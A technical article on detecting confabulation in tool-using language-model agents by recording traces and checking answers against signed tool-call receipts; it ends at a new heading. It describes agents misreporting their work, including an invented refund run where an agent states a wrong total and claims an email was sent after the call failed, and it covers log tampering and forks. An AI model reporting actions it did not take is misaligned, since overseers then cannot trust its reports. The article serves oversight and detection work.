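# Detecting confabulation in language model outputs by recording and checking tool-call traces

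## Confabulation, tool calls and what a record can show

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Many products now connect these models to tools such as web search, database queries and programs that send email. A model that works through a task with tools is usually called an agent, and it normally finishes with a short written account of what it found and did. The model generates this account the same way it generates any other text, so the account can contain a figure that no tool returned or report an email that was never sent.

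Confabulation is content that a model states as fact without support in the evidence it had, even if the content happens to be true. When a model answers from training alone, that evidence is hard to identify because nobody can look up which training documents stand behind a given sentence. When a model uses tools, much of the evidence reaches it as text while it works, and ordinary software can keep a copy. Anyone with the copy can later check the answer against it. This check can determine whether many claims were supported, but the copy contains nothing relevant to some others.

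### The word and its rivals

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage, who correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though the true figure is thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. Henry fills gaps in his memory with plausible answers that he believes, and he has no wish to deceive anyone.

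Older definitions required a confabulation to be false. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, cites one, "false verbal statement about facts", and argues against it. In a well-known kind of experiment, psychologists lead people to "remember" an event that never happened to them, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. If one of the subjects really did get lost in a mall, that person's memory is accurate, but it came about in the same way as the other subjects' false memories. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by missing evidence for the same reason, because a person without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident.

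A listener often cannot tell confabulation from memory. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story made sense. Only someone who knew MG's actual situation could have caught the error.

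Engineers use "hallucination" more often than "confabulation", and the word now covers almost any error a model makes. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 research papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation". The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) applies the term to "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", including output that diverges from the prompt or other input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. In a footnote, NIST reports the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, though "confabulation", a term from neurology, is open to much the same complaint. Tool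 results are input, so NIST's term covers an answer that departs from them, but not a lucky guess that contradicts nothing.

Two research papers use "confabulation" more narrowly, and in nearly opposite ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, even with identical instructions. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them in training. These exclusions suit their detector, which samples several answers to one question and measures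 how much their meanings differ. Kim and colleagues instead use the word for a confident error that persists through every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. The sotorasib error would not meet this definition, because the model sometimes answers correctly.

Both of these senses require the answer to be wrong, and a person checking an agent's work often cannot know whether it is. The checker does have a copy of what the tools returned, which can show whether an answer is supported but not whether it is true. This is the practical reason for defining confabulation by missing support. The definition also leaves intent aside, so if an agent reports sending an email that it never sent, the report counts as confabulation whatever process inside the model produced it.

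### What happens in a tool call

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. A tool call is a structured request from the model, containing a tool name and arguments. The harness is the software that carries out the request and passes the result back. A tool result is whatever the tool returns, including any errors. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris, as follows.

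1. The harness sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools, each with its name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model produces a tool call: the name of the weather tool, the argument "Paris", and an identifier for this particular call.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the corresponding code.
4. The harness sends the exchange back to the model, now with the tool result attached under the same identifier. In the example the result is a temperature of 25 °C.
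5. The model writes its answer, or makes a further call, in which case the harness runs that one too.

If the code fails in step 3, the model still gets a result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag that the harness sets to mark the result as an error.

In step 5, the model receives "25" as text and generates more text, which will usually repeat the figure but may not. The model can also write "I have sent the email" without having called an email tool, because writing the sentence and requesting the tool are separate outputs. Moore (2026), in *Deeper Dive*, distinguishes requesting a tool, executing it successfully and using its results correctly. An agent can succeed at one stage and fail at the next.

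A single sentence can depend on several claims about a tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A user who believes this is trusting that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes their subject lines and wasn't inferred from something else. The first two claims could be true even if none of the messages were about a deadline.

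Since every call of this kind passes through the harness, the harness can record each call and result as it happens, and the model does none of the recording. The trace is the ordered record of a run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, and each recorded step is an event. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's own servers. As Anthropic explains, the application then receives an account of what ran and what came back. The provider writes this account, not the model, and the application's owner has to rely on it.

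The trace also contains the model's own prose, which needs different treatment. If the model writes that it checked the database, the trace records that statement, but the statement is not evidence that the check happened. If the model's statements counted as evidence for one another, repeating a claim would make it better supported.

The environment state, meaning what the files, databases and accounts contain after a run, can differ from what the trace leads one to expect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". In Anthropic's terms, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

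A reviewer who has a trace can classify an agent's errors quite precisely. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with business software, has separate labels for several kinds. One covers invented values, such as an ID or web address that appears in neither the trace nor the user's request. Another covers actions that the agent claims to have performed but that are missing from the trace. A third covers claims of success despite evidence that the task was incomplete. All of these are classed as "hallucination" in *Agent-Diff*, but they are confabulations in the sense above because the run doesn't support them.

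### Grounded and true

A claim is grounded if something in the trace supports it, either a tool result or information the user supplied. This is separate from whether the claim is true. For example, "It is 25 °C in Paris" is grounded if the tool returned that temperature and true if that is the actual temperature, so it can be grounded and true, grounded and false, ungrounded and true, or ungrounded and false.

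| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The weather tool returned 25 °C, and Paris is at 25 °C. | The weather tool returned 25 °C from a faulty sensor, and Paris is at 18 °C. |
| **Not grounded** | The model called no tool and guessed. Paris happens to be at 25 °C. | The model called no tool and guessed. Paris is at 18 °C. |

Every claim in the bottom row is confabulation, including the correct guess. The faulty sensor case is not, because the model accurately reported what it received and the error came from the tool. A checker who has only the trace can tell whether a claim is grounded (its row) but not whether it is true (its column). The trace may contradict a claim that is not grounded, as it would if the tool had returned 19 °C, or it may contain nothing about the claim. These two situations call for different responses.

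A correct answer that lacks support is often harmless. An agent that mentions in passing that Paris is in France needs no tool result for it. Lack of support becomes a problem when the user asks for a lookup and the agent answers from memory. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, point out that this shortcut fails silently when the model's memory differs from the actual environment, and they measured how common the shortcut is.

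Researchers gave three models tools for listing folders and reading files, and asked them where particular functions and classes were located in 16 public Python code repositories. An answer counted as grounded if every identifier, file path and number in it had appeared in some tool output, and as correct if it contained all the expected items. None of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the three, were grounded; 49.7% were correct and 50.3% were incorrect. Gemma-4-31B had similar results, with 48.8% of its answers correct but ungrounded and none both correct and grounded. About half of the answers from the small Qwen3.5-9B were grounded, but nearly all of those were incorrect. Someone who scored only correctness would have preferred the large models and would not have learned that their correct answers were ungrounded.

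The most likely explanation is that the large models memorized the code during training. Correctness fell from 52% on the most popular repositories to 24% on the least popular, which the models presumably saw less often, although Elkoussy and Perez concede that popular repositories also differ in size and complexity. Their test fails an entire answer if a single number in it is missing from the tool outputs, which might make the models look worse than they were. But a language model that checked whether the same traces supported every factual claim accepted only 6.4% of all answers, compared with 20.9% for the test.

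The test is too generous to refusals. It counts them as grounded because they name no file or function that could fail the check. They are also scored as incorrect, although they assert nothing false. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of grounded answers rose, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals. A high grounded rate can therefore mean that an agent reports its evidence carefully or that it has stopped answering.

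Grounding also depends on whether an answer matches the record, not on how the model produced it. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, holds that a human memory is a confabulation because of its causal history, in that the person's present impression does not depend in the right way on the past. By that standard, a model that would have written "25 °C" whatever the tool returned has confabulated even if the tool did return 25 °C. The trace of that run looks exactly like the trace of a run in which the model used the tool's result, so comparing the answer with the record will not detect the confabulation.

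### A run with five claims

In this invented run, a user asks an agent to list the October refunds over $100, total them, and email Dana a summary. The agent has one tool that queries the refund database and another that sends email.

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| User's request | List October refunds over $100, give the total, email the summary to Dana |
| Tool call | Query tool: October refunds over $100 |
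| Tool result | 20 rows, with amounts that sum to $3,140; 7 rows give "late delivery" as the reason |
| Tool call | Email tool: the summary, to Dana |
| Tool result | An error |
| Answer | "20 refunds, totalling $3,410, more than in September. Most were for late deliveries. I have emailed the summary to Dana." |

Nobody told the agent that the query tool returns at most 20 rows. October had 31 refunds over $100, totaling $4,905.

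A claim is one statement in an answer that a checker can judge on its own as supported, contradicted or without evidence. The agent's answer, three sentences long, contains five:

1. There were 20 refunds.
2. They total $3,410.
3. That is more than in September.
4. Most of them were for late deliveries.
5. The agent has emailed the summary to Dana.

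## What to record during a run

Checking the five claims in the refund agent's answer requires different parts of the record. The count, the total and the reasons can be checked against the rows the query tool returned. Checking the comparison with September requires the query's arguments, which show that the agent asked only about October. Checking the claim about the email requires the status of the email call. A trace that holds all of this in a form a program can search could look as follows.

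```
{"id": "e1", "parent": null, "time": "09:14:02", "type": "run",
 "request": "List October refunds over $100, give the total,
             email the summary to Dana"}

{"id": "e2", "parent": "e1", "time": "09:14:02", "type": "model_call",
 "model": "example-model-2026-09-15", "system_prompt": "file:p1",
 "tool_definitions": "file:t1", "output": "requests call c1"}

{"id": "e3", "parent": "e1", "time": "09:14:05", "type": "tool_call",
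 "call": "c1", "tool": "query_refunds",
 "arguments": {"from": "2026-10-01", "to": "2026-10-31", "over": 100},
 "status": "ok", "returned": "file:r1", "shown": "file:r1"}

{"id": "e4", "parent": "e1", "time": "09:14:06", "type": "model_call",
 "model": "example-model-2026-09-15", "output": "requests call c2"}

{"id": "e5", "parent": "e1", "time": "09:14:09", "type": "tool_call",
 "call": "c2", "tool": "send_email",
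 "arguments": {"to": "Dana", "body": "file:b1"},
 "status": "error", "returned": "Message not sent",
 "shown": "Message not sent"}

{"id": "e6", "parent": "e1", "time": "09:14:10", "type": "model_call",
 "model": "example-model-2026-09-15", "final_answer": "file:a1"}
```

Entries that begin with "file:" point to longer texts in separate storage. The file r1, for example, contains the 20 rows.

Elkoussy and Perez recorded much less. For each call they kept the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the run. This was enough for their test of grounding, but other checks need more.

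| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Nobody can tell whether a rise in errors came with a change of model. |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | A figure that the operator supplied looks like one the model invented. |
| Tool definitions | A checker cannot tell what the model knew about a tool. The refund tool's definition does not mention the 20-row limit, so the model had no warning of it. |
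| Exact arguments | The 20 rows could be for October or for the whole year. |
| Raw result | Nobody can check a number, a name or a quotation. |
| Error status | A failed email looks like a sent one. |
| Time | A checker cannot tell how old a "current" figure was when the agent reported it. |
| Parent event | When several agents work at once, a checker may credit one of them with evidence that only another received. |
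| Final answer | The checker may judge a draft that the user never saw. |

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the parts of a model's work. An `invoke_agent` event covers the whole run and contains a `chat` event for each model call and an `execute_tool` event for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates this structure with a coding assistant. The refund run would produce three `chat` events and two `execute_tool` events under one `invoke_agent` event.

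Each event has named attributes. The ones that matter most for checking claims are these:

| Content | Attribute | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if available |
| Tool name and call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Yes, if available |
| Kind of error | `error.type` | Yes, if the call failed |
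| System prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Tool definitions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |
| Arguments and result of a tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Messages sent to the model, and its output | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |

The default record of the refund run would therefore contain the names of the two tools, the order and timing of the calls, and an error on the email call. It would not contain the model's answer. Someone who had kept a copy of the answer could use the record to show that the claim about the email was wrong, but could not check the total because the record lacks the amounts.

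OpenTelemetry leaves content out because it is often large and likely to contain personal data. In VS Code Copilot, the assistant in the demonstration, one setting adds the full prompts, tool arguments and tool results. Even then, the result attribute covers only successful calls. The event for a failed call gives the kind of error, such as a timeout, but a checker has to look for the error message itself in the input to the next model call.

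The conventions are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of August 21, they had the status "Development" and no official release there. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the changes, lists a renamed provider attribute in version 1.37 and new details for tool calls in version 1.38. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier keeps using the old names unless someone switches it over. An operator should store the version with each trace, because a program that looks for arguments under the wrong name won't find them and may treat the call as if it had none.

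### Logs from evaluation tools

Developers who test models usually want to read everything afterwards, and their tools record content by default. In Inspect, for example, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model event contains the full list of input messages, the available tools and the output, and a tool event contains the arguments, the result and any error (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.event*). If Inspect has shortened a result, the tool event also includes the result's size in bytes before and after, so a checker can see how much text is missing, though not what it was.

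By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, though users can ask it to store all of them, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. For other calls, a checker has to rely on Inspect's own rendering of what it sent. Inspect also records separate events for commands run in the sandbox, the isolated environment where agents run code, but these events keep at most 100 lines of output. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes functions for editing a log after the run that attach an author and a time to each change. But anyone with write access can also load a log, alter it and save it without that information, which is one reason to sign records.

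### What the tool returned and what the model was shown

The structured trace above has separate entries for what a tool returned and what the harness showed the model. The two are identical in the refund run, but a harness often shortens a long result before showing it to the model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the effect of this shortening on an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. Their harness cut off any result that exceeded a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window.

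Shortening the tool results removed some kinds of evidence almost completely, because the fields always came in the same order and the last ones were lost. Of two lists in the same set of shortened results, one reached the model in 99.3% of calls and the other in 4.7%. In a larger case from a real deployment, the cut deleted all 128 entries of the list that contained the faulty service.

It is less clear how often such cuts lead to wrong answers. When Sehgal and colleagues reintroduced the cut in a controlled experiment, the agent found the fault in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut. However, it made 28% more tool calls with the cut. The fault was conspicuous, and the agent could find it in other ways. In the deployment case, where the agent had no other way to find the fault, it succeeded in three of six runs with complete results and none of five with shortened results.

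A checker needs both the full result of each tool call and the shortened text the model received, because the shortened text alone doesn't show what the harness removed. Sehgal and colleagues could measure this loss because they had stored both versions of every result. Suppose the harness had passed the refund agent only the first 12 of the 20 rows, and the agent had still answered "20 refunds". A checker with only the full result would accept the count as grounded, although the model had received just 12 rows. If it had only the shortened result, it would flag the count but could not detect that the tool had returned all 20 rows. Confabulation depends on the evidence the model had, so the checker has to judge the answer against the shortened version. It can then compare that version with the full one to find out whether the harness withheld anything.

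A trace can also omit tool output that the model received. Of seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined, one shortens results only in its trace, so an accurate answer can look unsupported. Two others shorten the model's copy by position: langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents removes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters.

Truncated tool results can be rare and still affect most runs. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found truncation markers in under 1% of 56,164 tool results, but those results were spread over 367 of 600 runs. In the logs behind *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), no agent requested the second part of a truncated result.

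Some harnesses save a long result to a file instead and let the model read parts of it. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* describes one that does this by default for results of 10,000 characters or more, and shortens them only if it cannot save the file. This keeps the full result for the checker, but the model may read little of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that use a chemistry simulator, with the simulator's report either saved to a file or pasted into their input. With the file, the agents computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. The trace should record which parts of the file the model read, because the rest was never in its input.

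Long runs lose more information through context compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes how widely used coding agents do this. When the model's input is nearly full, the agent asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the original messages and continues from the summary. The input then contains model-written text in place of the original tool results.

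Some of that text has no source. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries from runs in a simulated set of apps, using an automated judge to look for each entry's source. The judge found no source for 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact identifiers and 67.7% of the open to-do items. It was cautious about accepting a source, so Min and Chen treat these figures as upper limits. In one run, the user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. In the summary, this became an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analyzed, the agent failed by carrying out a particular summary entry, and no tool output supported 22 of those entries.

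Summaries also leave things out. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, then tested a model on 20 of them. The model answered 8 correctly and reported the other 12 as missing. It did not invent answers in this small test, perhaps because the summary contained facts but no plans. But a checker who has only the summary cannot recover the missing facts either, because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, two different histories can produce the same summary.

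A trace should therefore keep the original messages and store the summary as a separate event, labeled as model-written. Google's agent toolkit, ADK, has an event type for this, and so does the trace format of the evaluation company LatticeFlow. Developers have little incentive to keep the originals for the agent's benefit, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no consistent improvement when agents could consult their full history on disk. The originals help the person checking the answer, because without them an invented entry in a summary looks like evidence.

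### Sub-agents, provider tools and hidden reasoning

Many agents delegate part of a task to sub-agents. A sub-agent's report reaches the main agent in the same form as a tool result, but a model wrote it. If the main agent repeats a figure from the report, the checker has to follow the parent identifiers down to the sub-agent's tool calls to find out whether any tool produced that figure.

The trace should also record why each sub-agent stopped. In one set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, 98 of 554 sub-agents returned nothing to the main agent, which could not distinguish this from a search that had found nothing. About half of the 554 stopped because they reached their step limit, so an answer such as "no other faults found" might rest on unfinished searches.

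Some sub-agents run on another company's servers. Unless the remote service shares its own trace, the caller can record only the request and the reply. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has different labels for remote agents and for agents within the same program, but these labels do not supply the missing events. Recording traffic at a gateway, a server through which all of a company's model calls pass, leaves a similar gap. Wang notes that a gateway does not record tools that run inside the application.

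When a provider runs the tool, its account of the call may differ from what the model saw. A customer of Groq, a company that hosts models, reports on Groq's community forum that its servers cut a large tool result before passing it to the model. The shortened text ended with a note that the full output was available in the response. If so, an operator who saved the response would have the full output and could easily mistake it for what the model saw. This is one user's report, but any operator can check for this by having a test tool return a long result and asking the model for the last line of that result.

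Some models write out intermediate reasoning that the provider does not release, which leaves a smaller gap. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's version 1.41 added reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that make up this reasoning), but Wang stresses that the conventions do not reveal the reasoning itself. In the refund run, a checker can see that two digits of the total were swapped, but may never learn at which step. The reasoning would not have counted as evidence for the total anyway, since it is the model's own prose.

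### Why a repeated call does not replace the stored result

A team that wants to save space might record only the arguments and repeat the call when someone questions an answer. This works if the tool always gives the same output for the same input. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* repeated all 11,007 simulator calls that its agents had made. Few tools are that predictable. If staff cancel one October refund and enter two more, the same query returns different rows, and an answer that was accurate when the agent gave it looks like a confabulation. Repeating a call can also have side effects, as when repeating the email call sends Dana the summary after all.

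When an agent reads a web page, the trace should contain the text that the tool returned, along with the address and the time, because the page may change later. A news site may correct an article an hour after an agent quotes it, and a checker who has only the link will compare the quotation with the new text.

Some harnesses prompt the model to repeat a tool call. When Pydantic's harness shortens or summarizes a tool result, it keeps no copy of the original and adds a note telling the model to run the tool again if it needs the rest. If the model does so, the trace needs a separate event for each call because the second result may differ from the first.

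### Storage, sampling, retention and redaction

Complete traces are expensive to keep. The software company Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, and half said their organization had received an unexpected bill for monitoring data in 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 56% had no way to measure the quality of their agents' output, although 62% frequently used agents to diagnose failures. While 85% thought it important to notice invented answers, 58% said they could reliably do so. The 58% figure is probably too high, because if both questions went to everyone, at least 14% of respondents said they could reliably catch invented answers but could not measure output quality. Splunk sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them.

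The easiest way to shrink a log is to store each repeated message only once, which loses no information. Each model call includes the conversation so far, so a log that stores every call in full repeats the early messages many times, and its size grows with the square of the number of steps. Inspect now removes this repetition and compresses the log better. UK AISI reports that typical agent logs shrank to about a tenth of their former size.

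Sampling, which means keeping only some runs, loses more evidence. If an operator keeps a random 5% of runs, about 95% of the answers that users later dispute will have no trace to check. Keeping only runs with an error is no better, because a confabulated figure causes no error. This filter would keep the refund run, but only because the email failed. If the email had gone through, the whole trace would have been discarded, including the wrong total. Many systems decide whether to keep an event when it starts, and none of the attributes that OpenTelemetry recommends supplying for that decision, such as the provider and the model, depends on the answer. An operator can avoid this problem by saving the content separately. OpenTelemetry allows for a routine that uploads messages to other storage, and recommends running it even for events that sampling discards.

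OpenTelemetry also recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data, since the operator can then restrict who reads the content while letting more people see the timings and errors. The trace contains only references to the files, and those references are useless once the files are deleted. Pydantic's harness keeps saved results forever unless the operator sets a time limit. The example in Pydantic's documentation sets it at six hours, so the results would be gone if a customer complained the next day. The operator should delete files and traces on the same schedule, and base that schedule on how long users have to dispute an answer.

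Redaction removes personal data from a trace and keeps the rest. How much this hinders later checks depends on the method. If the operator replaces every customer's name with the same word, a checker can no longer test a claim that three refunds went to one person. Replacing each name with its own code, such as "customer 7", preserves that check, although anyone with the key can still identify the customers. Binalyze's *AI Agent Events* describes software for investigating computer incidents. The software keeps a short redacted excerpt of each prompt and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the prompt's text. If someone later produces the original prompt, the hash can confirm that the text matches. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but an attacker can recover short items such as names and phone numbers from their hashes by hashing every likely value and looking for a match.

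An operator can also check the answer before redacting the trace, and store the verdicts with the redacted version. The verdicts are then based on the full evidence, but nobody can repeat the check if the verifier turns out to have been wrong.

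## Signed receipts for tool calls

Whether a trace needs protection depends on who might want to change it. The harness writes the trace, so the model can change it only if one of the agent's tools can write to where it is stored. If none can, a team checking its own agent for confabulation can use an ordinary log.

A receipt is a record of one tool call, signed by software the model does not control. It is meant to settle disputes, where an ordinary log is much weaker evidence. Suppose Dana complains that the refund summary never arrived, and the agent's operator produces a log in which the email call has the status "ok". Dana has only the operator's word that nobody changed the status from "error".

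### Hashes, signatures and linked logs

Comparing hashes can reveal an edited log entry or confirm the text of a redacted prompt. All the systems below use SHA-256, a hash function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of a refund amount produces a very different hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so someone who edits a log entry can replace its hash too.

Signatures prevent forged receipts by requiring a secret key. An HMAC is a hash computed from the text and a key together, and nobody can produce the right value without the key. But the verifier has to recompute the value with the same key, so anyone who can verify an HMAC can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this by using two keys, a private one for signing and a public one that can only verify.

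| Method | Who can create a valid value | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone | Anyone |
| HMAC | Anyone with the shared key | Anyone with the shared key |
| Public-key signature | The holder of the private key | Anyone |

An HMAC is enough when the operator both signs and checks the receipts. It would not help Dana, because she would need the operator's secret key to check receipts and could then use it to forge them. A public-key signature would let her check receipts without being able to sign them, though the operator could still sign a false one.

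Signing each receipt separately doesn't reveal that one is missing. In a hash-linked log, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so an edit or deletion breaks the link that follows. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a simulated log of 10,000 events, tampering with it at ten positions. The links exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. Both misses were at the last event, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a combined hash over each batch of 100 events exposed all ten of each.

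Neither measure detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect forks only after publishing the batch hashes on a public blockchain. An edit to a single log also goes undetected if someone recomputes every later hash. A linked log therefore needs a recent hash stored somewhere outside the control of the person who might rewrite the log.

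That place need not be a blockchain. For internal audits, *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a linked log on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two companies can use an outside log or timestamping service if they agree on one in advance, and a blockchain is worth using when they have not agreed on anyone to trust. The overhead is small in any case. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee network.

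These measures can't ensure that a log is complete, because a tool call that bypasses the recorder leaves neither an entry nor a broken link. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may also be false when they are first written.

### How NabaOS matches claims to receipts

NabaOS, the system presented in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, compares an answer with receipts before the user sees it. It works as follows.

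1. The harness runs a tool and creates a receipt, signed by HMAC with a key that the model never receives.
2. The harness gives the model the tool result and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to classify its own claims.
3. The model writes its answer and adds a list of claims. Each claim has a class of evidence and the identifier of the receipt it relies on.
4. A program looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the receipt's contents.
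5. The user receives the answer with trust labels, which range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

For the refund query, the receipt would contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this receipt | Yes |
| Tool name | `query_refunds` | Yes |
| Input hash | Hash of the dates and the $100 minimum | Yes |
| Output hash | Hash of the 20 rows | Yes |
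| Time | When the tool ran | Yes |
| Result count | 20 | No |
| Facts | Values that the harness extracts from the result, such as amounts | No |
| Duration | How long the call took | No |

The paper's text lists the result count among the fields the signature protects, but the published formula leaves it out. Under that formula, someone with write access could change the count from 20 to 31 without invalidating the signature. A checker who had kept the raw rows could catch this by checking them against the output hash and recounting them, but signing every field would be simpler.

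The receipt also has no field for errors, so a failed email would get the same kind of receipt as a successful one unless the code that extracts facts from the email tool's results includes the error.

The six classes of evidence come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes several sources of knowledge. The examples here are adapted to the refund agent.

| Class | Example | What NabaOS checks |
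|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "There were 20 refunds." | The count and facts in the receipt match the claim |
| Inference | "Most were for late deliveries." | The data behind the inference exists |
| Comparison | "That is more than in September." | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "Reuters expects rates to rise." | A tool fetched a page from that source |
| Absence | "There were no refunds in August." | The tool returned an empty result |
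| Ungrounded | A claim with no evidence | Nothing; NabaOS flags the claim |

The check on inferences is weak. The rows give reasons for the refunds, so the claim about late deliveries would pass, although only 7 of the 20 rows support it. The user would at least see that the claim was an inference. The paper's description of the matching step gives no procedure for comparisons, so it is unclear how NabaOS would notice that the agent never queried September.

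The classification depends on the model listing its claims and labeling them correctly. About 92% of answers from Claude included the list, compared with 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models. NabaOS treats an answer without the list as entirely ungrounded. If a model labels an inference as direct tool output, NabaOS has to fall back on a rougher comparison with the facts in the receipt.

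According to the paper, NabaOS can detect invented tool calls without these labels by checking whether a receipt identifier exists. But the model supplies the identifiers in the same list as the labels. If it leaves out the list and writes only "I have emailed the summary to Dana", NabaOS has no identifier to look up.

The signatures add little to catching confabulation here. The harness both creates and reads the receipts, so an unsigned trace would expose an invented identifier or a wrong count equally well. Signatures become useful when receipts leave the harness or when other people can write to their storage.

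Genuine receipts can also end up attached to the wrong claims. To prevent this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, compute a single hash over the claim, its exact position in the answer, the source passage and the events that led up to it. They swapped claims, passages and other parts between records 1,280 times, and their verifier caught 1,275 of the swaps. It caught 99% of the cases where a claim had been moved, while a system that stored citations and traces separately caught 18%.

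### The NabaOS benchmark

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* tests NabaOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each consists of a user's request, simulated tool results and an answer. The answer is sound in 600 scenarios. The other 1,200 contain inserted errors of six types, 200 for each type.

| Inserted error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
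| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a different name or price | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web address the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Checking answers against receipts had a false alarm rate of 4% and took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. The best of the other methods tested, a small trained classifier, detected 68% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. Comparing the meaning of each claim with the text of the tool results detected 52% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 18%.

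The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%, and the two figures should match because the types are equally common. Each type's rate is based on 200 scenarios, so it should be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, but none is.

Web addresses had the lowest detection rate, 78.4%, because NabaOS checks them without receipts. Some agents browse the web on servers that the harness cannot observe, so there are no receipts for the pages they read. NabaOS instead fetches each cited address itself, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Fetching can fail if a site limits or blocks requests, or if the page has changed. A successful fetch shows only that the page exists, so this check misses an agent that cites a real page from memory without opening it. If the harness records fetches, looking for the address in the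 trace is a better test.

With fault injection, researchers know where every error is, so they can calculate a detection rate without paying people to label each claim, as they would for ordinary answers. However, the test includes only errors the researchers thought of. In this benchmark, an invented tool call comes with an identifier that does not exist, which is what NabaOS checks for. A real agent might cite no identifier, or cite the receipt of a call that failed. The paper acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and occur in different proportions.

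The reliability of a flag also depends on the proportion of answers that are faulty. Two thirds of the benchmark's answers contain an error. If only 50 of every 1,000 answers in a product contained one, a verifier that catches 87% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones would flag about 44 faulty answers and 38 sound ones.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

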